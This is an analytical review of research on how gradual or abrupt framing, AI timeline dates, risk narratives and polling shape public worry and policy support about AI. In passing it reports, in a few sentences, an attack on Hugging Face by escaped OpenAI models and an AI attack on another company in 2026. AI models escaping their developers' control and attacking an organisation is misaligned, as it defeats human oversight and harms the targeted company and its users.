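In a second experiment, the researchers asked 398 people whether the graph they saw contained a "changepoint". None of the graphs was built with a sudden shift, but 73% of people who saw a lake graph said there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely about when it happened. Across both groups, people who reported a changepoint rated the impact of climate change at 7.65 on average, compared with 6.7 for the rest. The researchers defined a changepoint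 loosely, as a point with a "pronounced deviation" from the usual pattern, so some people may have said yes because of one unusual winter.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of someone looking for a shift. For each year, the model works out how well the data would fit if one pattern held up to that year and another held afterwards:

P(shift in year *i* | data) ∝ P(data | shift in year *i*) × P(shift in year *i*)

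Before the data are included, the model treats every year as equally likely to be the point of a shift. For the lake, each pattern is defined only by a chance of freezing, so the model can account for more years without a freeze only by a change in that chance. For temperature, each pattern has an average and a spread, so the model can attribute much of a slow rise to ordinary variation between winters. It therefore located shifts more sharply in the lake data. When the researchers set the model to assume that temperatures varied much less than they really did, it found sharper shifts there too.

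This explains why a reasonable person might be fooled, but the model assumes that a shift happened and leaves only its timing uncertain. It doesn't allow for steady change, and people who knew that was possible might do better.

The illusion also seems to explain only a small part of the effect. Among people who reported a changepoint, the average rating was 7.95 for those who saw the lake graph and 7.21 for those who saw temperatures. Among everyone else, the averages were 6.95 and 6.53, so the lake graph went with higher ratings even when people saw no jump. If the lake group had reported changepoints only as often as the temperature group, and nothing else had changed, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from about 0.77 points to 0.60. By this rough calculation, the illusion explains about a fifth of the gap, although a yes-or-no question can't measure how dramatic the jump seemed.

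Some of the remaining effect may be emotional, since a lost skating season is easier to care about than a warmer average. In an experiment with 200 people, Liu and colleagues showed the same yes-or-no data labelled either "froze" and "did not freeze" or "below 29 °F" and "above 29 °F". The more emotional labels mattered when the trend was unclear, but made little difference when it was obvious. Yes-or-no graphs may also simply be easier to read.

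### How strange weather becomes normal

People can notice every step of a change and still underreact if they keep revising their idea of what is normal. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people make this adjustment to weather. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Temperatures had moved further from that average in some places than in others, so the researchers could estimate how people's reactions depended on the weather they had recently experienced.

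People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold. But the extra posts disappeared once a county had experienced such weather at the same time of year for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather mainly against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Unusual heat apparently lost its novelty even faster, though the estimates were less precise.

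To check whether people had stopped posting because the weather no longer bothered them, the team measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts gloomier after five to ten years of exposure. Moore, quoted in Kerlin's *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, said that extreme temperatures "still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

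This is good evidence that people stop remarking on a change that still harms them, but weaker evidence that they stop worrying. Someone may post less about hot summers because everyone already knows about them. The study also covered less than three years of posts, so the five-year figure comes from comparing places with different histories, not from following the same people. In a preliminary analysis, the team did find that belief in climate change was related to how unusual local temperatures were by recent standards, but wanted more research before drawing conclusions about support for policy.

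A moving baseline can hide a very large change if the change is slow enough. Suppose winters warm by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each one with the winter four years before. Every winter seems 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after 40 years, when the total warming is 2 °C. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to a climate model with high emissions and found that the average American would consider the year cooler than expected about a quarter of the time throughout the 21st century.

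AI improves too quickly for this to work in quite the same way. On the doubling path from earlier, someone who compares new AI with last year's always sees it handle tasks eight times as long, which should be hard to miss. If people got used to AI as slowly as they got used to the weather, new systems would be far beyond what they considered normal. But even though each year would add eight times as many hours as the last, the yearly improvement would not seem to accelerate, because it would be eightfold every time.

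### Getting used to AI

Most people, however, don't see task lengths. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may notice no difference between a system that can work alone for eight hours and one that can work for 64. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the casual observer to a spectator beside a racetrack. Cars going 150 and 400 miles an hour both pass in a flash, though the second is far more impressive. According to the post, AI now makes major leaps from month to month, but people who only glance at the headlines may see steady progress.

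Using AI might also make it less frightening. In *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast introduction from March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled that a few years earlier everyone in AI seemed to be discussing extinction. Then people began using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and the subject faded. The boiling-frog effect could explain this, but people may also have learned from experience that the products were less dangerous than they had feared, or news organisations may have lost interest in the story.

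Neither account measures habituation. A study modelled on Moore's could compare how much people post about a new AI ability in places where AI use became common early and places where it came late. It would also need a measure of mood like hers, because falling interest alone wouldn't show whether people had grown numb to a danger or had reasonably stopped being afraid.

### Waiting for a fire alarm

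People may also fail to react because nobody around them is reacting. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), bases its argument on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each group member had independently been as likely to act as a student who was alone, about 98% of groups would have reported it.

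The smoke came in gradually in every case, so its pace can't explain the difference. Each student was trying to look calm while checking how the others reacted, and mistook their calm for a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else knows. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people can leave when they hear it without looking foolish.

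Yudkowsky argued that AGI would never have such an alarm. Grace (2021) restated the claim as saying that no development in AI would prove the problem clearly enough for everyone to know that panic was socially acceptable. One reason is that people can explain away each milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Another is that even insiders misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also complained that leading researchers would accept that AGI was near only when they could see how to build it with their current tools, which would be far too late for a warning.

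The argument has held up well for technical milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the debate, notes that people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, but that most people did not draw that conclusion when AI passed them all. Even an AI attack on another company in 2026 did not settle the matter, because Marcus and others blamed human carelessness.

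The social part of the argument looks weaker after 2026. When the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed pacing the frontier, it became somewhat harder to dismiss a politician or employee who favoured a slowdown as a crank. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic involved no technical breakthrough either, but it was like someone leaving the smoky room, and the very large audience for the post that followed let people see that others had noticed too.

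Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this. He thought that very near the end the signs might be so blatant that some people would feel able to say AGI was perhaps 10 or 15 years away, while others still disagreed. This makes his prediction hard to refute, because nobody knows how near the end 2026 is. His explanation is easier to test, because researchers could ask people how worried they are about AI and how worried they think others are. If most people were worried but believed that most others were not, they would be in the position of the students in the smoke.

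One reader commented on the essay that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood, and suggested that the AI field could pick a somewhat arbitrary advance as its alarm and practise responding to it. OpenAI later proposed requiring stronger safeguards at fixed capability thresholds, which would also have developers agree on the signal before it arrived. Liu and colleagues end their manuscript with similar advice about climate change, which is to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of warning people that temperatures are gradually rising.

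### From frozen lakes to AI

Liu's climate experiments showed participants graphs of the past, so they don't show that essays such as Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes the future in words, make people complacent. Liu recommends describing climate change in "concrete, either-or terms" (quoted in the British Psychological Society's *Binary presentation climate data makes people take notice*), such as the loss of ice hockey and white Christmases. That advice is plausible, but it goes beyond the experiments, which only compared graphs.

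Altman's essay also describes progress in both ways, as one smooth curve and as a series of yes-or-no milestones. He reported that agents had arrived in 2025, and he forecast novel insights for 2026 and perhaps useful robots for 2027. If yes-or-no facts make change more vivid, these milestones might have counteracted the soothing title. We can't tell from the experiments whether the title or the milestones made the stronger impression.

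AI already produces plenty of yes-or-no news, such as whether a model has proved a theorem. But most of these milestones happen only once, unlike the yearly freezing of a lake, and the next headline is about something else. They are also often good news. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms nobody, unlike the loss of a lake's ice to skaters, so people could be impressed by AI's progress without becoming more afraid of it. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are more like floods than warm winters, and Moore and colleagues thought people might find it harder to get used to floods, storms and wildfires than to temperatures.

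A writer who wants people to take AI more seriously could still borrow Liu's method. On the doubling path, "AI can now do a week's work alone, and a year ago it couldn't" is as true as "AI's task length is still doubling every four months", and probably more striking. Whether the first statement is also honest depends on what readers take from it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* defends the lake graph as showing an equivalent trend without selecting data misleadingly. But the graph also led more people to believe in a jump that never happened. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* warns that such visuals may lose some of the data's complexity.

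More than half of the people who saw the smooth graph also reported a changepoint, so it was not a neutral alternative. And sometimes the yes-or-no fact matters most. A skater needs to know whether the lake will freeze, and a company needs to know whether an AI can break into its network. As the example of the 30-step break-in showed, a first success doesn't prove that AI has suddenly leapt ahead. A writer can avoid giving that impression by also reporting how far earlier models got, so that readers learn about both the danger and the earlier progress towards it.

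## Do messages about AI timelines change worry or support for policy?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman told readers that superintelligence was close and that the change would be manageable. Researchers have tested these two kinds of message separately. In some experiments, they gave people different dates for the arrival of powerful AI, and in others, hopeful or frightening accounts of what AI would do.

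### A date for losing one's job

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned each person to read that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that got no date. In the texts, experts predicted that AI and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineering, teaching and nursing. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

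Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or limits on automation, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology than in the control group, but no more support for any of the policies.

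UC Merced's news article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. These statements are hard to reconcile. The abstract contradicts the first as a general claim and is compatible with the second. The "slightly more anxious" people were probably those who had read any date at all, since the combined comparison showed more concern among them.

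These results don't show that a distant date is more frightening than a near one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a difference between two groups would have to exceed about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A rise in worry of 0.12 in the 2060 group would then be significant and a rise of 0.10 in the 2026 group would not, although the two are practically the same. But if a near date strongly increased worry, the 2026 group should have been clearly more worried than the control group, and it was not.

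This is surprising given construal level theory, a psychological theory that the study draws on. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near events concretely. Someone who has booked a holiday for next year thinks about resting, but the night before the flight they think about their passport. The prospect of losing a job in 2026 should therefore have made people think of next month's rent, while the prospect of losing one in 2060 should have remained abstract. Self-interest should also have made the later date less worrying, because a worker who was 35 in 2024 will be 71 in 2060 and probably retired.

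Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found the 2060 forecast more credible. Someone who doesn't believe a forecast has no reason to worry about it, however near the date. But they acknowledged that they had not tested this explanation, and surveys of people's expectations give it only mixed support. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reported that many respondents in Sweden thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that in 2023 Americans' median guess was that AGI was two years away, excluding those who thought it would never happen. A date of 2026 should have sounded reasonable to most of the rest, unless they thought AGI could arrive without taking many jobs.

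*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, found that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years. If disbelief limited the effect of near dates in 2024, such dates might have more effect now. Repeating the experiment with new dates, and asking people whether they believed them, would be a cheap way to test this.

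People who believe AI timelines are short may still not support the policies on offer. Someone who expects to lose their job within two years might doubt that a retraining programme could start in time. Menon and Zhang link their result to a larger body of research showing that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it.

### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

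Many critics argue that talk of AI extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

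Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

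The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests, which matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of these would appear to be supported by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

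| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
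| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of these results suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this. The clearest effect is that the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

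Participants in the third experiment, including those who had just read about extinction, rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because the question asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened. Perhaps a ten-point scale left too little room to rate human extinction far above biased software, or perhaps people did not take the catastrophe literally.

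Rating scales can also miss trade-offs between dangers, because people can give every danger a high score. A legislature has limited time and a funder limited money, so either might neglect one danger to deal with another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from describing AI in human terms, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

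### Which dangers move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and had to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and existential risk all scored badly, with existential risk last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

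The researchers say they want to mobilise the public. They hope people worried about jobs or children will demand measures such as independent audits, which could later help prevent catastrophes too. They admit that this later benefit is not guaranteed. That aim of mobilising the public is a reason to check the messages they wrote, especially since each theme had only three. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality, was so unpopular that it accounted for most of the mental health theme's poor score. But the researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it rank last.

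The method produces a ranking, which can hide how close the messages are in effect. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12% of readers to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10%. Readers might prefer the jobs message nearly every time, so the extinction message would rank far below it despite working almost as well. Participants were also guessing what would move them to act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

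Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of death, they struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced, and they underestimate exponential growth. In earlier research, even highly educated people who knew about this last bias still underestimated how fast a doubling quantity grows. Readers of a gradual description might therefore accept that AI is improving smoothly and still find the predicted result absurd. The message test can't show whether this happened, because it measured which messages people preferred, not why they preferred them.

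A gradual story may make people more receptive to warnings about remote AI dangers by presenting each danger as the next step after one they already recognise. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI risk. The most compelling case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models, and only then came to future catastrophes. This was a consultancy's research on small groups without random assignment, so it can't establish that the order caused the reaction.

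### Hopeful and gloomy speeches

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing reassurance. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Few participants knew much about the technology. In the control group, 24% knew that language models work by prediction, and about 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per thousand workers in their country. Even so, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and nearly two-thirds wanted politicians to intervene.

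The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote AI and automation while protecting workers. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

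Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. They could also sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 (p = 0.033) | +4.0 (p = 0.001) | +6.7 (p < 0.001) |
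| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 (p = 0.014) | +5.5 (p < 0.001) | +12.1 (p < 0.001) |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 (p = 0.017) | −3.5 (p = 0.005) | No significant change |

This is some evidence that reassurance can reduce demand for government action, though the effect was small and came entirely from people who had been pessimistic beforehand. The gloomier statements raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic. The speeches therefore seem to have moderated opinions more than they hardened them.

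But the politicians also promised different policies, so readers may have been reacting to the promises as well as the forecasts. Support for particular measures did not closely follow the forecasts. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, although some of these increases were not quite statistically significant.

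Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one, which made no clear difference to people's willingness to sign a petition. This also complicates the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which Americans picked jobs as the most motivating subject, because reading a gloomy speech about jobs did not make people noticeably more willing to sign.

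The balanced statement most resembles the companies' essays, which usually combine reassurance with warnings. It made people more likely to want government action and less likely to act themselves. A company's essay might have the same effect, but the statement was a politician's speech about employment, which is weak evidence of how people would respond to an essay about superintelligence.

Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only around 3% did so on the website. The researchers could not match these signatures to the speeches people had read, so the effects in the table concern only what people said they would do.

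None of the measured effects on support for policy lasted. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other news to think about. People who hear the same message every week might also react differently from those who read it once.

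Menon and Zhang's null result makes it unlikely that a nearer date has a large effect on policy preferences, but their experiment could easily have missed a small one. The pessimistic speech's effect on the demand for intervention was about 0.14 standard deviations. With 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang had about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about a one-in-six chance of detecting one as small as the optimistic speech's.

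### Changing the words or changing the facts

People who object to gradual framing often object to particular words, such as "gentle". An experiment from the first half of 2026 suggests that a text's wording may matter less than its content. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions that described the systems in human terms, such as how the models "think", while the others got the same information in more mechanical language. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

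The human language made almost no difference. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions measured and was inconclusive on the other. But readers of the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed opinions than if it had not, a ratio called the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor for safety testing was about 37.

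Part of the change in the safety testing result could reflect the questions themselves, because participants answered different ones before and after reading and the Doomsday comparison had no control group. The evidence on loss of human control was inconclusive, even though the packet was about catastrophic risks. With only 97 readers, the experiment may have been too small to detect a change.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift in a survey of people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew more about the subject changed their minds less. The audience had chosen to attend and began with a very high estimate, so a talk might affect other people quite differently. The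 survey also had no comparison group to show how much of the rise came from being asked twice.

Hou and colleagues found little sign that changing only the wording of a message changes opinions, which framing research calls an equivalency effect, but clear signs that changing its content can. This fits an older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, in which Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures alone, including menacing film robots, had no effect.

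The word "gentle" may still be harmful, because readers can take it as a promise about how the future will turn out, whereas describing a program as if it thinks tells them little about their future. Hou and colleagues also tested only a single reading session, so they couldn't determine whether small effects accumulate over years of exposure.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers told one group that AI would arrive smoothly and another that it would arrive abruptly while keeping the date and consequences the same. Menon and Zhang changed the date, Hoes and Gilardi changed the kind of danger, and Battiston and colleagues changed whether the forecast was good or bad. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three more survey experiments, with 7,867 American adults, but all the messages were about how AI works and the bias in it. The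 climate experiments did vary how sudden a change looked, but they used graphs of past winters.

The missing experiment would need four texts, each describing the same final level of ability.

| | Near date | Distant date |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | AI improves with every release until, in 2030, it can do almost any office job | AI improves with every release until, in 2060, it can do almost any office job |
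| **Abrupt** | AI changes little until 2030, when within weeks it becomes able to do almost any office job | AI changes little until 2060, when within weeks it becomes able to do almost any office job |

Every text would continue with the same paragraph about possible benefits and dangers, and none would use words such as "gentle" or "explosion". A control group would read only that paragraph, with no description of pace or date. Including this group would help show whether any difference between the smooth and abrupt texts arises because smoothness calms people or because abruptness frightens them. The comparison would be imperfect because the control group would also see no date.

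The researchers should measure perceived severity, nearness, worry and priority separately, along with support for policies and how soon people want the government to act. Participants could then choose whether to send a real message to their representative, since stated intentions are unreliable. The researchers could test Menon and Zhang's explanation by asking participants whether they believed the forecast. A second survey two months later would show whether any effect lasted.

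Another question could test what readers understand by "smooth". Participants would read that AI will go from one-hour tasks to 512-hour tasks by a certain date, then guess the length of task it could do halfway to that date. An answer of about 256 hours would show that they had pictured steady growth, since repeated doubling gives only about 23.

The texts unavoidably differ in how soon AI affects people's lives. On the smooth path, AI becomes useful, and perhaps disruptive, well before the final date, so a reader could reasonably worry about it sooner. The abrupt path leaves life unchanged for longer but gives people less warning. If the smooth text caused more worry, that might be because readers understood that the effects would start earlier. The researchers could check by asking people when they expect AI to first affect their own lives.

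The sample would have to be fairly large. A reasonable target is a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is equal to about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that 64% of people would normally answer yes. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting an effect. The comparison between smooth and abrupt combines readers from both dates, so each of the four texts would need about 785 readers, or 3,140 in total. A control group of 1,570 would bring this to about 4,700.

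Two other aims would require many more people. The smooth and abrupt groups would need about 10,700 readers in total to detect an effect as small as the 2.6 points by which the optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention. Testing whether smoothness matters more when the date is near means comparing one difference with another, which is much noisier. Detecting a gap of 0.1 between those two differences would take about 12,500 readers, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues recruited in three countries.

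Even then, the experiment would test only how people respond to a description. To study how they react to gradual change as it happens, researchers could send participants short news bulletins about an imaginary AI system for two months. One group would read about a small improvement every week, while the other would read of no progress until the last bulletin, which would report all the improvements at once. Both groups would end up with the same information about the system's abilities, so any difference in their worry would come from the timing of the news.

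## Did public alarm fall while companies spoke of a gentle transition?

AI companies sounded calmest between December 2024 and the end of 2025. On the whole, surveys from those months show Americans' worry about AI holding steady or rising. If the companies' language had made people complacent, worry might have fallen. On some measures it had fallen earlier, in 2023 and 2024.

Differences in how polls ask a question can look like a change in public opinion. In September 2026, 39% of Americans surveyed by the polling company Ipsos for Reuters said that AI was having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A month later, 57% called AI bad for society in an Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported. Opinion had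 probably changed very little. In the October poll, 42% chose "good", so almost nobody gave an answer other than "good" or "bad". In an earlier 2026 survey described in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), most people called AI's impact mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run statistics, notes that comparable long-term data on opinions about AI are rare.

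### The questions pollsters have repeated

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The 2021 version began with an explanation of what AI programs do, so that year's figure is not strictly comparable.

YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It first put the question to 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). Later results come from late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*), March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026), with samples of only about 1,100 people each. Since December 2024, YouGov has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative.

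| Survey date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about human extinction | YouGov: negative for society | What the companies were saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | 37% (older wording) | | | |
| Dec 2022 | 38% | | | OpenAI had just launched ChatGPT |
| Apr 2023 | | 46% | | OpenAI had said it preferred a gradual transition |
| July–Aug 2023 | 52% | | | OpenAI had called for inspections of superintelligence projects |
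| Nov 2023 | | 43% | | |
| Aug 2024 | 51% | | | |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | | 36% | 34% | Altman was about to say that AGI would "matter much less" |
| Mar 2025 | | 37% | 40% | OpenAI published its safety page |
| Apr 2025 | | | 41% | |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% | 47% | Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Mar–Apr 2026 | | 45% | 46% | Amodei had published his January warning |
| June 2026 | 52% | | | OpenAI had begun to sound more worried |

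Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the largest change in the table. During that period, millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, and well-known researchers were warning about extinction. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew's margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points, so movements within that range mean little.

Concern about extinction fell from 46% to 36%, but the poll that recorded the low point ended on 3 December 2024, just before Altman made his remark about AGI mattering less. The year when companies' language was calmest therefore can't explain the fall, which fits better with the idea that people stopped thinking about extinction once they were using chatbots for emails and homework. By the end of June 2025, less than three weeks after Altman's essay appeared, concern was back up to 43%. With samples this small,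 the rise from 37% in March is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. The 13-point rise from December to June in the share expecting AI to be bad for society is far too large to be due to chance.

Two other repeated surveys show Americans becoming more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. *The Gentle Singularity* and OpenAI's forecast that life would feel "surprisingly constant" both appeared between those two polls. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

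The critics' best evidence comes from a narrower YouGov question. In August 2024, 48% of employed Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. By June 2025 only 31% did, a large drop even for a subsample of perhaps 500 workers. By spring 2026 the figure was back up to 41%. Workers might have been reassured for a time, by the companies or by still having jobs. But the share concerned about losing their own job or hours barely moved. It was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in spring 2026.

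These questions also don't measure how strongly people feel. Someone slightly more concerned than excited gives Pew the same answer as someone too worried to sleep, so alarm could deepen without changing the figure. YouGov's question separates degrees of concern, and the share of people "very concerned" about extinction has hardly changed. It was 19% in April 2023, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in spring 2026.

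### Younger people grew more worried and the middle-aged less

Pew's flat average hides two opposite trends. Pew Research Center (2026) breaks down the share who are more concerned than excited by age.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

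In 2023, people aged 50 to 64 were 17 points more likely than people under 30 to be mainly concerned, but by 2026 they were 8 points less likely. Gallup also found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

The case of young adults is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity with AI breeds complacency. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. It also reports that 49% of all adults use a chatbot, up from about a third in 2024. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a similar increase in the share of adults who had tried a major AI tool, from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the latest survey. If using AI reliably made people calmer, national levels of alarm should have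 fallen as use grew.

Regular AI users look calmer. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and only 27% expected it to be bad. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it every week, so this comparison can't show that using AI reduces worry. For young people, a job market that seems to be closing may outweigh any comfort that comes from using AI. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

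The complacency theory fits middle-aged people better. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen in every Pew survey since 2023, by 12 points altogether. They moved into the "equally concerned and excited" group, while the share who were more excited than concerned was only 8% in 2026, about the same as three years earlier. Pew's data don't explain the shift, but a blog post from OpenAI seems an unlikely cause, since younger people grew more anxious over the same period.

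### The polls of autumn 2026

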